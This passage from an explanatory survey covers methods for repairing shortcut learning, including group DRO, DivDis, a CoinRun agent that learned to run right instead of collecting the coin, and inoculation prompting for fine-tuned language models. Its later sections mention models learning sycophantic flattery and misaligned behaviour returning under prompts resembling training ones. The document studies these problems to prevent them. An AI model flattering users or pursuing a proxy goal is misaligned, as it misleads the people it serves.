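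Barsbey and colleagues kept p fixed within each dataset, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if counterexamples were rarer. Their batches of 100 examples contain 2.5 counterexamples on average at p = 0.975. At p = 0.999, only about one batch in ten would contain any, and the network might memorise them before they did much to reduce its reliance on the shortcut.

### When very few counterexamples remain

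Label errors do more damage as p rises. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the photographs. A cow on grass labelled "camel" looks like a counterexample because it is grouped with the camels on grass. At p = 0.95, there would be about 19 of these false counterexamples and 49 real ones. At p = 0.99, there would be about 20 false ones and only 10 real ones, and reweighting would multiply the loss on all of them by a large factor. Early-error methods have the same problem, because a network that recognises a mislabelled cow as a cow is counted as making an error.

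Even with correct labels, a few examples may not represent their group. Group DRO protects against a change in the proportions of the groups but not against a change within a group, such as from cows on beaches in training to cows in deserts when the model is used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) studies this problem with versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits in which the smallest groups change between training and testing. On these datasets, it compares its own method with group DRO, last-layer retraining and progressive data expansion, all of which need group labels.

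*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares repairs on training sets of only about 800 to 1,200 examples. Group DRO gave fairly consistent improvements and did better than last-layer retraining, although both used the same number of examples from the smallest groups. According to the study, this is probably because group DRO can change the whole network and learn from the full training set. The result differs from what Izmailov and colleagues found on larger datasets, perhaps because ordinary training on so few examples produces weaker features. In one dataset, the original network misclassified nearly all the examples in the smallest groups, and group DRO corrected only about half of them.

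*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups become even smaller when the same data contain several shortcuts. If the 1,000 photographs had two independent shortcuts, each with p = 0.95, both would point to the wrong label in only two or three photographs. With three such shortcuts, there would be about an 88% chance that no photograph had all three pointing to the wrong label, in which case at least two of the 16 groups would be empty.

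## Repairs when the training data contain no counterexamples

At p = 1, there are no counterexamples to upweight. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, two of the four groups are empty, and no weight can give an empty group any influence. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed all 240 counterexamples from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 7.0% with ordinary training, 26.5% with Just Train Twice and 47.1% with group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

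The missing information has to come from outside the labelled training set. A developer may have unlabelled examples of animals without their usual backgrounds, or may be able to describe the shortcut in words or make new counterexamples.

### Predictors that disagree on unlabelled data

Suppose the developer has some unlabelled photographs that include cows on sand. These show where the two rules give different answers, but without labels they can't show which rule is right. DivDis, the method Lee and colleagues propose, uses these disagreements.

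1. Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which has to predict the training labels.
2. On the unlabelled photographs, penalise the heads if their answers are statistically related.
3. Label a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The loss for the first two steps is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

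Here L is a head's ordinary loss on the training set, and I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much you can learn about one answer from the other. D penalises any difference between a head's overall mix of answers and the expected mix of classes, which discourages the head from giving the same answer to everything. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every new photograph by reversing its answers, and both would still be using the background.

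The table gives worst-group accuracy on datasets from which they had removed every counterexample.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

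DivDis used unlabelled data and 16 extra labels that the other methods did not have, so the comparison mainly shows how much that information helps. The labels alone were not enough. When Lee and colleagues trained two separate networks on Waterbirds and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, because both networks had learned much the same thing.

Choosing between heads takes few labels. If one head follows the animal and the other the background, the label of a single cow on sand decides between them. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, one well-chosen label was enough, while labels for randomly chosen images worked with a budget of 32. Lee and colleagues also prove that, with N heads, a number of random labels equal to

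$$\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

is enough to find the best head with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best two. For two heads, a gap of 50 points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this comes to about 35. A person may not need new labels at all. For the digits and vehicles, a heat map of the regions that each head responded to in one training image was enough to tell the heads apart.

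The gain was smaller on chest X-rays, where a chest drain is a common but imperfect sign of a collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis.

### How the mix of unlabelled data matters

Let q be the share of unlabelled photographs in which background and animal agree. If the two classes are equally common, a head that follows the animal and a head that follows the background have a mutual information, in bits, of

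$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

The mutual information between the predictions of the two heads the developer wants is zero at q = 0.5, so DivDis can find that pair. It is one bit at q = 1, where the heads always agree, and at q = 0, where every unlabelled cow stands on sand and the heads always give opposite answers. In both cases, DivDis penalises the desired pair as heavily as two identical heads.

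*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that rewards plain disagreement. D-BAT worked best at q = 0 and DivDis at q = 0.5. On the digits and vehicles, moving away from a method's best mix lowered its accuracy by up to 30 points. The differences were smaller on CelebA, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender was the shortcut. The table gives average accuracy after training at p = 1, with a version of DivDis that trains its predictors one after another.

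| Method | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, one predictor at a time | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

In the Waterbirds experiment, Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's balanced validation set as their unlabelled data, so q was 0.5, the best value for DivDis. A developer who collects photographs from the same source as the training set will have a q close to 1 and gain little from DivDis.

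Disagreement alone does not lead to the intended feature either. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new examples there can be 2n − 1 predictors, none more accurate than guessing, such that any two agree on at most half of the examples. The method works only if the network learns the intended feature more readily than most other rules that fit the training data, so the choice of network matters a great deal. On Waterbirds at p = 1, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with its second-best pretrained network, and adding more heads did not close the gap to the best one.

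Which network performs best can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts, one that MLPs tend to learn and one that ResNets do. When D-BAT's unlabelled data contradicted the MLP's shortcut, the MLP reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. When the data contradicted the ResNet's shortcut, the MLP reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

Repair is even harder when the data contain several shortcuts. Lee and colleagues combined four small images, each fully correlated with the label, into one. With four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest image, a photograph of an object, was 53.4%, barely above guessing and well short of the 68.7% achievable from the photograph.

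### An agent that adapted without new rewards

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the platform game in which agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

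The adapted agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any rewards. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each goal and picked the coin. After another 100,000 steps of training on its own estimate of that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version without the human choice, which pursued the average of the two goals, got the coin in 65.42%.

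The evidence is limited to one game, and outsiders can't easily check it because the algorithm is proprietary. Two of the five researchers, Armstrong and Gorman, worked for the company Aligned AI. The adapted agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The experiment didn't include an agent trained with true rewards on random coin positions. Comparing the two agents would have shown how many of those misses came from enemies and obstacles and how many from the wrong goal.

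### Describing the shortcut to a language model

Developers who know what the shortcut is can sometimes counter it without new data by using *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, leave the training responses unchanged, and remove the instruction when the model is in use. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. A mention of ambiance therefore perfectly predicted whether a rating was high or low, but the model still had to use other content in the review to tell a 3 from a 4. They reversed the correlation in the test set.

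Most of the six inoculation prompts told the model that reviews about ambiance had higher ratings. Averaged over at least ten training runs, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction at test time. Control prompts with similar sentences about food or shoe size helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. The method also worked when the shortcut was food instead of ambiance.

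Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, so the training data never showed one habit without the other. They then checked which habits appeared when the models were given neutral prompts. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with ranges across two neutral prompts.

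| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1–2% | 0–3% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 35–75% | 0–4% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96–100% |

The model trained with a neutral instruction learned both habits, writing in Spanish and writing in capitals. When the training instruction asked for one habit, the model mostly learned only the other. The habits separated less cleanly when the instruction asked for Spanish, and that instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well.

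### Why the instruction helps

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising to the model. If the instruction already leads a model to expect Spanish, Spanish answers produce little error, so training does little to make the model answer in Spanish in general. A shortcut slows the learning of an intended feature in much the same way, by removing the errors that the feature would have corrected, but here the developer uses the effect deliberately.

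Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a rough formula. Let t be the level of a behaviour in the training responses and e the level that the instruction produces before any training. The change in the behaviour under a neutral prompt is then

$$k\,(t-e),$$

where k measures how well the effects of training carry over from one prompt to the other. Suppose that every training response flatters the user, that k = 1, and that the original model never flatters without being asked. Training with a neutral prompt raises flattery by 100 points. If an instruction already produces flattery in 90% of responses, training with it adds only 10.

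The formula implies that prompts which elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better against learning it. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment, but only 0.57 to 0.69 in three other settings. The formula also predicts a side effect. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, empathetic responses with prompts that asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

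Another experiment by Tan and colleagues tests the explanation more directly. They first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, a model trained with the same prompt spoke German as Bob too. A prompt therefore seems to help only if the model already connects it with the behaviour.

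### Where inoculation fails

Every inoculated training prompt contains the instruction, so the data do not show what the model should do without it or with a similar instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) cites evidence that misaligned behaviour can return under prompts resembling those used in training, and finds the same weakness in its own variant, which uses an invented word in the instruction. Test prompts that resembled the training prompts but left out the word all raised the rate of misaligned answers, though they had made no difference before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice. Even negating the instruction often brought the behaviour back, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

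Small changes in wording can also affect how well the method works. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In the restaurant task, when prompted at test time to rely on ambiance, the inoculated model did so more than a normally trained one. Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, and someone must identify the unwanted behaviour in advance to use the method.

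*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to remove that last requirement. It traces the correlation between wanted and unwanted traits to the way people select training data, and proposes a method for finding the unwanted trait without supervision. The paper acknowledges that a model can't distinguish the two traits statistically from the fine-tuning data. Any such method must therefore rely on something else, such as what the model learned in pretraining, and may identify a different trait from the one the developer wants to remove.

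### Making new counterexamples

The most direct repair is to add counterexamples, which brings p below 1 so that the methods for partial correlation can be used again. Adding 20 to the 1,000 photographs would lower p to 0.98. In experiments, small numbers of counterexamples were enough for some tasks but not for others.

Rare counterexamples take a lot of work to collect. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal on the wrong background, finding 20 means looking through about 20,000. Looking where the shortcut is likely to fail, such as on farms by the sea, takes less work and may reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought of. In a simulated environment such as CoinRun, the developer can create counterexamples by moving the coin.

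Writing or editing examples avoids the search but requires the developer to know the shortcut. Developers can edit images, as in Waterbirds, or text, as in the biographies that Matton and colleagues used. But editing can introduce a new cue. If only the counterexamples have the rough edges of a cut-out, the rule "follow the background, but reverse it when the edges are rough" fits every training example. The developer can prevent this by editing some ordinary examples in the same way, such as by pasting cows onto grass as well as sand.

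To compare the value of new labelled and unlabelled examples, Lee and colleagues gave ordinary training and last-layer retraining between 4 and 128 labelled examples from the target data, using the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without counterexamples. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128. But it also had access to the whole validation set, which for Waterbirds contains about 600 unlabelled counterexamples. DivDis therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but still requires collecting counterexamples.

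### Cost and outside knowledge

| Source of information | What the developer must know | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | Which of the resulting predictors is right | Many inputs in which the features come apart, and from 1 to about 35 labels |
| Description | The shortcut, and words for it that the model understands | One instruction, plus tests of different wordings |
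| Collected counterexamples | Where the shortcut is likely to fail | A search, and a label for each example |
| Written or edited counterexamples | The shortcut and how to change it alone | Writing or editing, and checks for new cues |

Inoculation takes the least effort of these repairs for a language model with a known shortcut, but its protection depends on the prompt. Unlabelled data are more useful when the developer doesn't know the shortcut, provided that the shortcut and the intended feature disagree often enough in those data. At p = 1, averaging a model's predictions over edited copies of an input can't replace these repairs if the model hasn't learned the intended feature, because removing the shortcut's influence then leaves the model little to predict from.

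All of these methods need someone to decide which feature is intended. A developer who wants to sort animals and one who wants to sort landscapes could have the same photographs and labels, and an algorithm that receives nothing else will produce the same model for both. More computation or a better optimiser would not change this. If the algorithm also had unlabelled photographs, it could produce both rules, but each developer would still have to choose between them.
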